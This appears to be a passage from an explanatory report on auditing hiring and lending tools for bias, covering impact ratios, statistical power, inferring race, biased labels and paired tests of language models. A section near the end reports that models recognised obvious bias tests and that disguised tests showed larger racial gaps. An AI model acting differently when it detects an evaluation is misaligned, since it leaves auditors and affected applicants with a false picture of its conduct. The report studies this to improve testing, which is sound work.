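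Raghavan and Kim warn that using the ratio as a target while building a tool creates further problems, including gaming. A developer could raise the example's ratio to 0.80 by randomly selecting five more people from the 69 the tool rejected in group B. Only 6 of those 69 are qualified, so probably none of the five would be.

The rule's official standing is now also in doubt. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. The EEOC planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported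 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would remove official guidance on how to defend a test but leave Title VII in force.

### Combined groups

A tool can pass for women and for older people and still fail older women. Suppose that the 400 applicants in group A consist of four equal groups of 100, and that the tool selects these numbers:

| | Younger | Older | Selection rate |
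|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 50 | 49% |
| Women | 50 | 32 | 41% |
| Selection rate | 49% | 41% | 45% |

The impact ratio is 0.84 for women and 0.84 for older applicants, so the tool passes on both, but for older women it is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. Averaging over a broad category hides the problem. The same would happen if an auditor treated all "Asian" applicants as one group when the tool disadvantaged only some of them.

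Testing every combination of groups isn't practical. Two sexes, three age bands and six ethnic groups make 36 combinations, or about 14 people each among 500 applicants, so few that chance would cause many false alarms. The auditor therefore has to choose which combinations to test. It is better to choose before seeing the results, since a search through all 36 will usually find an apparent disparity by chance. Earlier complaints, or a job history requirement that penalises career breaks, would be a good reason to include older women. The auditor can still publish figures for the other combinations without judging whether they pass.

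Legal requirements may not cover the combinations of groups that matter. Neither New York's required combinations nor the four-fifths rule includes age. Age claims fall under a separate federal statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded from its opinion. The EU's draft standard at least starts from a list that includes both sex and age.

### Individual and causal measures

Group measures compare averages, which can be equal even when individuals are treated unfairly. Ferrara describes a model that favours members of a group because of one feature and penalises them because of another, so that the overall selection rates are equal. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) describes two kinds of test for unfairness to individuals. Individual fairness tests check whether similar people get similar treatment. Counterfactual fairness tests, which are causal,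 check whether the decision about a person would change if only the protected attribute were different.

These tests come closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know and can identify the decision that went wrong. They can also show whether a gap follows from job-related differences. Ferrara offers a black-box method that removes the influence of task-relevant features from both the ranking and the protected attribute, then checks whether the two are still associated. If they are, the tool may be ranking women below men with the same relevant features.

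The weakness of individual fairness is that someone has to decide what makes two people "similar". If two applicants have the same skills but attended different universities, or one took a two-year career break, someone has to judge whether those differences count. Ferrara's method requires the same decision, because the auditor has to list the task-relevant features. If the list includes education, the result excludes any gap between men and women that arises from differences in education.

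The result of a counterfactual test depends on what the auditor changes along with the attribute. For example, a hiring tool might reject everyone under 175 centimetres tall. If the auditor changes only an applicant's recorded sex, the decision stays the same and the tool passes, although it rejects most women. If the auditor also changes the applicant's height to what it might have been had they been the other sex, the tool fails. Choosing between these tests requires a causal model of how sex affects height, and such models are much more disputable for traits like work experience or writing style. An impact ratio would expose the height rule without a causal model.

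Ferrara proposes another test that doesn't need a causal model. A second program tries to guess each applicant's group from explanations of the tool's decisions, which show how much each feature contributed. If the guesses are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the tool treats the groups differently. But where base rates differ, even a perfect tool could fail the test, because evidence of being qualified would appear more often in the explanations for group A. The test therefore runs into the same conflict as the group measures.

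Individual and causal measures are most useful as a supplement to group measures. They help explain why a group measure shows a gap and can catch unfair treatment that averages hide, but they can't replace a count of who gets selected from each group.

### What measurement can settle

Some disagreements about the example are factual, and the most important is whether the records correctly show who is qualified. Suppose that past managers underrated 10 people in group B, whom the records list as unqualified, and that the tool selected one of them. Group B would then have 40 qualified applicants, of whom the tool selected 25, so its true-positive rate would be 62.5% instead of 80% and would no longer equal group A's. The COMPAS data raise the same doubt because they record arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct. Better records could settle such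 questions. The impact ratio would still be 0.69, because it doesn't depend on who is qualified, and this is a good reason to report it even where it makes a poor pass mark.

Records can't settle what an employer owes group B if its base rate really is lower. People who think employers should reward existing qualifications will favour equal opportunity, while those who think the gap reflects unequal schooling, and that employers shouldn't pass it on, will favour equal selection rates. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) treats many common measures as special cases of equality of opportunity that rest on different moral assumptions. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes that the tests also leave open which groups deserve protection, a question that may be too contentious for an algorithm to decide.

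American law contains the same disagreement. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court objected to requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" against a group, even when the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. An employer that set a lower threshold for group B to equalise selection rates would satisfy a demographic parity test by making the kind of race-based decision the Office objects to.

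Tolerances also depend partly on values. Ahmad and colleagues count a system as biased if any widely accepted measure shows a disparity above zero. Given the impossibility results, this definition covers almost every imperfect tool used on groups with different base rates, so an auditor needs a tolerance above zero. The auditor can at least work out how many people a tolerance could affect. Five percentage points in the true-positive rate is one or two people among 30 qualified applicants and 1,500 among 30,000.

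Comparing the tool with its alternatives is a firmer basis for a limit than choosing a round number. If another tool found as many qualified people at the same cost with an impact ratio of 0.75, the employer would struggle to justify its own tool's 0.69. The decision is harder when the alternative costs more or works slightly less well. Watkins and colleagues wrote in 2022 that lending regulators may ask a bank to show that its model is the least discriminatory of those that provide sufficient value. The Office of Legal Counsel would defer to the employer whenever the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. An auditor can measure how much each reduction in the disparity would lower accuracy or raise costs, but somebody else has to decide how much of either an employer should accept.

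## Collecting enough data to detect a disparity

An auditor who has chosen the groups, the measure and the tolerance may still have too few records to reach a verdict. The hiring tool in the running example selected 180 of 400 applicants from group A and 31 of 100 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.69. A different 500 applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio, even if the tool always gives the same person the same answer, because chance affects who applies.

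### What 500 applicants can show

Statisticians usually work out the confidence interval for a ratio on the log scale, where the error is more symmetrical. The standard error of the log ratio, which measures how much it varies by chance, is approximately

√((1 − 0.45)/180 + (1 − 0.31)/31) = 0.159.

The log of the ratio is −0.373. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and then exponentiating gives a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.94 for the ratio. The interval excludes 1, so the audit is good evidence that the tool selects group B less often. But the interval includes 0.8, so the audit is too imprecise to show whether the true ratio meets the four-fifths rule.

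Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, whose term under the square root is about seven times as large as group A's. If the employer found records for 3,600 more applicants from group A, the interval would still run from 0.51 to 0.92. With ten times as many records for both groups and the same selection rates, it would run from 0.62 to 0.76, which would settle the matter.

Measures that look only at qualified people rely on even smaller samples. The tool selected exactly 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, but group B had only 30 of them, so the 95% interval for the gap is about 15 percentage points either way. In an income-prediction example, *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found that comparing true-positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

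An audit of prices needs a different formula, and the wrong one can hide a disparity. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, tested whether a pricing factor stood in for race at 34 Illinois car insurers. The usual method fits one statistical model with race and one without, then treats the two results as independent, although both come from the same prices. It flagged no insurers, while the corrected formula flagged 16. The data described ZIP codes rather than individual customers, so Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration, not a judgment of any company.

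### Proving that a difference is small

A system passes an ordinary significance test unless the data provide strong evidence of bias, so a small sample makes the test easier to pass. With a fifth of the records, the auditor might see 36 of 80 people selected from group A and 6 of 20 from group B. The ratio would be 0.67, slightly worse than before, but the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

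An equivalence test instead requires proof that the difference is small, in line with the EU's draft standard on bias. Huang and Hooker borrow it from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two medicines act alike. The tool passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, which for the four-fifths limit means between 0.8 and 1.25, and fails if the whole interval lies outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. To keep the risk of a wrong pass at 5%, the auditor uses a 90% interval. In the example, this interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so the verdict is insufficient information.

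The price of this approach is that acceptable tools need a lot of data to pass. A test's power is its chance of detecting what it looks for when that is really there, in this case a ratio above 0.8. For 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 5%, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × ((1 − a)/a + (1 − b)/b) / (log(r/0.8))²,

where a and b are the groups' selection rates and r is the true ratio b/a. If a is 45%, the formula gives these rounded figures:

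| True impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 540 |
| 0.90 | 1,200 |
| 0.85 | 4,800 |

A selective employer needs data on far more applicants. If the tool selected 5% of group A instead of 45%, showing that a true ratio of 0.95 exceeds 0.8 would take about 8,200 people per group. An uneven mix of applicants also raises the total. With four applicants from group A for every one from group B, as in the example, the 45% case takes about 1,380 people from group A and 340 from group B, or 1,720 in all instead of 1,080. An employer that receives 100 applications a year from group B would need more than three years to collect that many, and the vendor may well have changed the tool by then. Pooling several employers' records would be quicker but could hide a disparity at one of them.

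The choice of test therefore determines who is disadvantaged when data is missing. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors look for proof of unfairness, and that internal auditors who want to conclude that a model is fair use an equivalence test, which looks for proof of fairness. The equivalence test is the better default for a regulator because the employer controls the records. But with this test, many small employers will get no verdict on tools that may be acceptable.

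### Smaller groups and more comparisons

Splitting the applicants into combined groups makes each estimate less certain. The 100 older women in the earlier example had an impact ratio of 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.91. The interval includes 0.8, so we again can't tell whether the true ratio is below four-fifths.

Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect any disadvantage. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated that if a tool rejects 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the result is statistically significant. They also split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, training and auditing a new model each time. For one small group, the disparity exceeded a fixed limit of 10 percentage points in about half the splits. Their own test, which accounts for group size, found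 no significant violation in any of them. Their test is more consistent, but its failure to find a violation in such a small group is not evidence that the group was treated fairly.

Running many tests also raises the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tested 36 combined groups at the 5% level and the results were independent, chance alone would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting a real disparity of a given size then takes about twice as many people in each group.

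If a tool must pass an equivalence test for every group, extra tests don't make a wrong overall pass more likely, so no correction is necessary. But they do make an acceptable tool more likely to fail. A tool that is acceptable for all 36 groups, with an 80% chance of passing each test, would pass all of them only about once in 3,000 audits. The auditor needs much higher power for each group, or fewer groups.

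### Testing as the records arrive

Deployed tools produce new decisions every day, so auditors can test them repeatedly. But an auditor who runs an ordinary test at the 5% significance level on each month's new records has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tool is fair. Sequential tests control the false-alarm rate over the whole period.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe such a test as a series of bets by a sceptic who thinks the tool is unfair. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money. At each step the auditor looks at the tool's decisions on one applicant from each group and multiplies the money by

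1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B).

A decision is 1 for selection and 0 for rejection. The stake, λ, may depend only on earlier results. With a stake of 0.2, the money grows by 20% when the tool selects only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 20% when it selects only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

If the true selection rates are equal, the sceptic gains nothing on average, whatever the stake. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 1 in 20 chance that the money ever reaches 20 units. The auditor can check after every pair, stop as soon as the money reaches 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. At the example's selection rates and a stake of 0.2, reaching 20 would typically take about 160 pairs, more than the 100 that group B can supply.

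In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues found that repeated ordinary tests could raise false alarms more than half the time, while the betting test kept its false alarm rate within the set limit. The betting test also worked when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, and it can include a tolerance. Earlier sequential methods relied on the Bonferroni correction to check several groups at once, according to *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026).

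The number of decisions needed rises steeply as the true gap approaches the tolerance. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited income-prediction models with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, using a sequential test that can also end in a pass. When the gap in selection rates was 17 points, the test needed about 200 queries on average to find a violation. At 9 points it needed about 2,400, and at least a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict. With a gap of about 8 points in true-positive rates, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive. Unlike the betting test, this one has no exact guarantee on its error rates.

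### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows each applicant's group. Even where the law permits an auditor to use this data, the employer or lender may never have collected it. American mortgage lenders must ask for applicants' race and report it, but the rules generally bar lenders from collecting it for other kinds of credit.

Asking people is the most direct solution. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that, as an exception to that bar, lenders may invite applicants to identify themselves voluntarily for compliance checks. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 24 of the 31 selected applicants in group B answered but only 36 of the 69 rejected ones did, perhaps because stronger candidates felt safer answering. The group's selection rate would appear to be 40% instead of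 31%. If whether people answered in group A was unrelated to the outcome, the impact ratio would rise to 0.89 and the tool would seem to pass.

The usual substitute in the United States is to infer race from names and addresses. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts with the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname and adjusts it for where that person lives. Suppose 70% of people with a surname are white and 30% are Black, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there has a probability of being Black of (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1), or 63%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group.

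Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the accuracy of a version that also uses first names. The data covered more than 38 million voters in six southern states that record self-reported race. These are the shares whom the method classified correctly:

| Self-reported group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
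| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Much of the gap between Asian women and men comes from women who take the surname of a husband of another race. An audit of Asian women would therefore miss many who married outside the group. Dasanaike found that these women differ politically from other Asian women, and they may also differ in income or career, which would matter to a lender or an employer.

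The accuracy of inferred race also depends on the place and the personal details available. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021), predictions from surname and address alone missed about 29% of Black voters, and adding first and middle names cut this to about 20%. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (Decter-Frain, 2022) compared methods in four states, found large differences between them, and advised researchers to check their method on the population they study.

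Such errors can raise or lower a measured disparity. Random errors shrink it because they mix the groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) reports that, in North Carolina data, the method labelled about 65% of Black voters as Black, and about 74% of the people with that label were Black. With similar errors in the hiring example, 35 people from group B would be counted in group A, and 23 from group A would be counted in group B. If the errors were unrelated to the tool's decisions, the impact ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.79.

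Errors related to the outcome can exaggerate a disparity instead. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. If the rich neighbourhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants and the poor one has the reverse, the true approval rates are 70% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assumes that everyone belongs to their neighbourhood's majority race will measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

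Counting each person fractionally, for example as 70% white and 30% Black in the rich neighbourhood, gives the correct gap here because the lender treats neighbours alike. If the lender discriminated directly, favouring white applicants over their Black neighbours, this method would understate the disparity.

Xin and colleagues found both effects when they compared car insurance premiums. Using self-reported race, they found that Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. Mixing alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. With inferred race, however, the gap was $3.42, because the errors followed neighbourhood patterns that also affected prices. The gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters were too small, so no single correction factor would fix all three estimates.

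In a 2013 enforcement action, evidence based on BISG supported a $98 million penalty against the car lender Ally, and critics disputed whether the method was reliable enough for that. An auditor who has to infer race should at least ask a sample of the same applicants to report their race, and check how errors in the inferred race relate to the tool's decisions.

Privacy-preserving matching would avoid guessing. A statistics office might hold people's ethnicity while the employer holds the tool's decisions. Software would match the two sets of records in encrypted form and release only the totals for each group. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure protocols for this were lacking. Small groups are a problem here too, because a total for three people can reveal something about each of them. The software could add random noise to the totals to protect these people, but an error of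 five in either direction in group B's 31 selections would move the impact ratio to 0.58 or 0.80.

### Biased labels

The record of who was qualified can be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called a label, such as a manager's rating or a repaid loan, and an auditor compares the model's decisions with that label. If the outcome results from unequal treatment, the label is biased. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the past practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

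Suppose managers underrated people in group B and a tool learned to copy their ratings perfectly. Judged against those ratings, the tool would have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero in both groups. It would pass tests of equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Tools score better on these measures the more closely they reproduce the managers' prejudice.

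The auditor could still see from the impact ratio that the tool selects group B less often, but not why. Fair ratings of a less qualified group and unfair ratings of an equally qualified one can produce identical records, and any measure calculated from those records will have the same value in both cases. A larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer. In the earlier variation where managers had underrated 10 people in group B, the true-positive rates actually differed by 17.5 points, but with 100 times as many applicants, the auditor would report a gap of zero, give or take 1.5 points.

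Detecting the bias requires evidence from outside the records. Assessors who don't know the applicants' groups could re-examine some of the 70 people in group B whom the managers recorded as unqualified. Researchers found bias in a well-known health-care tool in a similar way, by comparing its label, the cost of care, with how ill patients were. The second measure must not share the first one's bias. For example, assessors who see only the managers' written comments may repeat the managers' mistakes.

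A model trained on biased labels can be less biased than the people who produced them. Huang and Hooker describe a 2025 study of microloans by Hu, Huang, Li and Lu, in which algorithms trained on biased human decisions partly reduced the bias even without a fairness correction. Removing the bias from the training data further reduced the bias in the algorithms' decisions, but doing so requires knowing what the original bias was.

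## Testing language models for bias

In a paired test, an auditor gives a language model the same résumé or request more than once, changes only the name or another group signal, and compares the outputs. Because the model can rate any résumé the auditor writes, the auditor can invent the applicants and so avoid missing group records and biased labels. The names suggest which groups the applicants belong to, and applicants with the same résumé are equally qualified. In a benchmark test, the auditor asks the model questions with known stereotyped and neutral answers.

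Social scientists developed paired tests to study human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The gaps in language models are often about as small, so minor flaws in a test can hide or create them.

### A paired test step by step

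*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a video interview transcript.

To choose names, they first trained a statistical model on North Carolina's voter file to predict race and sex from a name, then kept the 20 full names most typical of each of eight groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men. With only one or two names per group, a result might reflect something peculiar to those names.

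They then built eight versions of each application. They changed the pronouns and titles to match each new name, replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities picked at random, and removed any mention of a husband, a wife or the applicant's ethnic background, because these details could contradict the name. To check that the models could infer the applicant's race and sex, they asked each model to state them. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

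The next step is to repeat some runs, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily testers can mistake this noise for bias. Suppose a model ignores names and its scores vary at random around the same average. With six groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 2.25 times the gap between two repeated runs, because six numbers spread out more than two. In an earlier draft, the researchers interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. The right comparison is with the gap that noise alone would produce among six scores.

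The tester also has to choose what kind of answer to ask the model for. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked for a yes or no on whether to call the applicant. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, for about 6,000 real job advertisements.

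In the analysis, only the pairs with different answers reveal a gap. With GPT-3.5, the white applicant alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. Its statistic here is

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186,

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Each advertisement supplied four pairs, which are not independent, so Gao and colleagues also repeated the analysis with whole advertisements as the unit. The conclusions held.

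### What the hiring studies found

In the most recent broad test, reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing.

| Study | Models | Hiring test | Result |
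|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, up to early 2024 | 801 real applications in 8 versions, rated 1 to 5 | Women and ethnic minorities generally rated slightly higher |
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs, yes or no to a call | GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants and men; later models showed no clear gap or the reverse |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 older models | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions, salary estimate | Men's estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
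| Morla and colleagues | 4, tested in 2026 | 24 invented profiles in 6 versions, scored 0 to 100 | White men lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points, in the four significant results |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, tested in 2026 | 12 invented profiles under 40 names; rated, accepted or rejected, and ranked | No significant gap after correction |

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is more informative than most because they also ran equivalence tests. In hiring, the tests ruled out a gap in ratings as large as 0.09 points on a five-point scale and a ranking penalty as large as 0.067 places. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. They also added artificial disparities to the data as a positive control. Their method reliably detected the larger ones, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

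### Why the studies disagree

Audits have produced different results partly because the models have changed. Gao and colleagues tested OpenAI models and found that GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training have reversed it. But they had found that GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants, the opposite of Gao and colleagues' result. The two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, since companies update hosted models under the same name, but they also gave the model different tasks.

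Even within one study, the gender a model favors can change with the task. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. This fits the table, where men did better only in the salary test and in GPT-3.5's yes-or-no decisions.

Lukk then varied the format systematically, using 600 requests for financial help and 14 models. The models favoured ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minority groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage, allowing ties in the rankings, and did not find it. They think part of the original reversal may have come from forcing the models to rank similar requests without ties.

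Rewording the instructions seems to matter less than changing their content. Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their prompt into a foreign language and back, four times, and the gaps changed little. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their hiring prompts and found an effect of only −0.01 when they compared identical applications. Their initial comparison had shown an effect of −0.32, which suggested that wording reversed the gap, but the Black names in that subsample happened to be on weaker applications. Other studies have found larger effects of wording, and two paraphrases in one domain are too few to settle the question.

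*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet and found that realistic context had a much larger effect. Simple instructions to avoid bias had appeared to work in tests with little context. When the researchers added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. An employer should therefore test the full prompt it uses, including its own job descriptions and selection limits.

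The order in which candidates are listed also matters. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or sex on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. To control for this, a tester can rotate the order so that every group appears equally often in each position.

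### What a name signals

Names that signal race also signal social class. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their test, the answers matched the intended race almost perfectly, and the answers about social class varied with race. First names also go in and out of fashion, so a name may suggest an age, though none of the hiring studies in the table measured this. A gap between two names may therefore reflect class or age as well as race. The gap is still a problem for the applicant with the less favoured name, but it is weaker evidence of racial bias in particular.

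Signals other than names and pronouns can add to a gap. In Keita and colleagues' résumés, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". The team reran 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap. Most of the rest came from the descriptions.

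In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling race: first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results. A test with only one signal would get the direction of the racial gap wrong 32% of the time, if the direction that most signals agree on is taken as correct.

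Some of the signals were weak. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in only 9% to 36% of prompts with typically Black first names, depending on the list of names. Gaebler and colleagues' check found 90% agreement, but it used full names, and Tonneau and colleagues let the model answer "unknown". A model may also respond to a signal without inferring race. OLMo2-7B never identified users as Black from African American dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than any other model's. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals and reporting each separately, which would at least show readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of signal.

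### When the model recognises the test

Asking a model to rank four résumés that are identical except for the names is an obvious bias test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models such sets, the models ranked all four candidates as equal every time. The models also described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked an open question about its purpose.

The models also gave equal ranks to résumés that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which is reasonable when candidates are equally good. The equal ranks are therefore not evidence that the models were fair or that they were hiding a preference.

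A disguised test avoids this problem by giving the candidates in each set different qualifications and rotating the names so that every group has equally strong applications across the whole test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, models' responses mentioned being in a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help, and found an average racial gap of $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones. This difference makes disguised tests the safer choice, but it doesn't prove that recognition caused the difference, because the disguised requests also gave the models more reasons to divide the money unequally.

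### Whether the tool can judge anyone

A tool that gives every applicant the same score would pass any paired test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) therefore tested 13 versions of eight public AI platforms for both bias and competence.

For the bias test, Webster asked the models to score three résumés from 1 to 100, each under 18 different names from six groups and with no name. The results had no consistent direction. The fast version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower with a name from any of the six groups than with no name. A tester who compared only one group with the nameless résumé might conclude that the model was biased against that group in particular, when it scored all six lower.

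For the competence test, Webster submitted each nameless résumé for all three jobs. For a job in human resources, the fast version of ChatGPT gave 83 to the candidate with relevant experience and 61 and 24 to the other two. The fast version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. In another test, Grok gave 15 to a service worker applying to be a finance director, but 92 when the résumé contained finance terms used nonsensically.

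In the bias test, Grok had given the two better-qualified candidates the same average score under every group's names as with no name. That result alone would look like excellent evidence of fairness. The models tested were free versions from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current products, but the competence check takes little enough work to include in any paired test. The simplest way is to add some pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified.

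### Benchmarks

A typical benchmark question might describe a man and a woman who both applied for an engineering job, and ask which of them was bad at mathematics. The description doesn't include that information, so the neutral answer is that nobody can tell. The tester counts how often the model picks the stereotyped answer across many such questions. Morla and colleagues describe three well-known benchmarks. BBQ covers nine protected categories, StereoSet tests words and sentences, and CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ only slightly.

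Benchmarks cost little to run, and every tester can use the same questions, but the scoring method affects the result. Gao (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that counting a model's choices tends to show more gender bias than measuring the probabilities behind them. For example, a model that gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 51% and the neutral one 49% could choose the stereotype every time. Gao also found that a model's answers change when the prompt looks more like a test of gender bias.

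The larger problem is that a benchmark score may not predict what the model does in a real task. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and others that found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. They also cite work by Bai and others in which models that passed explicit tests of bias still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to audit with fewer queries, criticises template-based benchmarks for matching real use poorly. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, so the score partly measures memory. A good benchmark score is therefore little evidence that a hiring tool is fair, though a bad one is still a reason to investigate.

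### What paired tests can establish

Despite these problems, paired tests have an advantage over audits of real outcomes, because the tester controls what differs between the applicants. Gaebler and colleagues also calculated impact ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only a rating of 5 counted as selection, worse if 4 or higher counted, and about the same if 3 or higher counted. The estimates were imprecise, and an impact ratio can't show why a gap exists. In the paired test, the applicants had the same qualifications, so qualifications couldn't explain a gap.

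This control matters most when people disagree about the cause of a gap. Suppose the employer in the running example attributes its impact ratio of 0.69 to differences in qualifications. If changing only the names on the résumés changes who gets selected, those differences can't be the whole explanation.

Even if changing the names has no effect, the tool may still disadvantage a group in other ways. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex fairly accurately from what remained. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites similar leakage from anonymised résumés in nine open-weight models. A paired test that changes only names will miss any penalty for job histories or ways of writing that are more common in one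 group, so an auditor still needs the outcomes of real applicants.

### Free text and agents

A written assessment has no single score to compare, so Keita and colleagues counted words about warmth and agency in the models' short recommendations. Recommendations for women had more words about warmth and fewer about agency than those for men. Much of this difference came from the résumés, which already described women as "empathetic" and men as "decisive", and it shrank sharply once the team excluded those words.

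Lists are also hard to compare. When GPT-4o-mini suggested jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé, the two top-five lists shared roughly three titles on average. A tester can't interpret that figure without knowing how much the lists differ when the model receives the same résumé twice.

Agents are language models that carry out a task in several steps, often using other software. Morla and colleagues approximated them with prompts that told a model to reason first, to simulate a panel discussion or to state whether it needed more information. The gaps between groups did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate, though the study was too small to rule out such a trend. The rate of requests for more information also did not differ significantly between groups. A difference would have been a form of unequal treatment even if the final decisions were equal.

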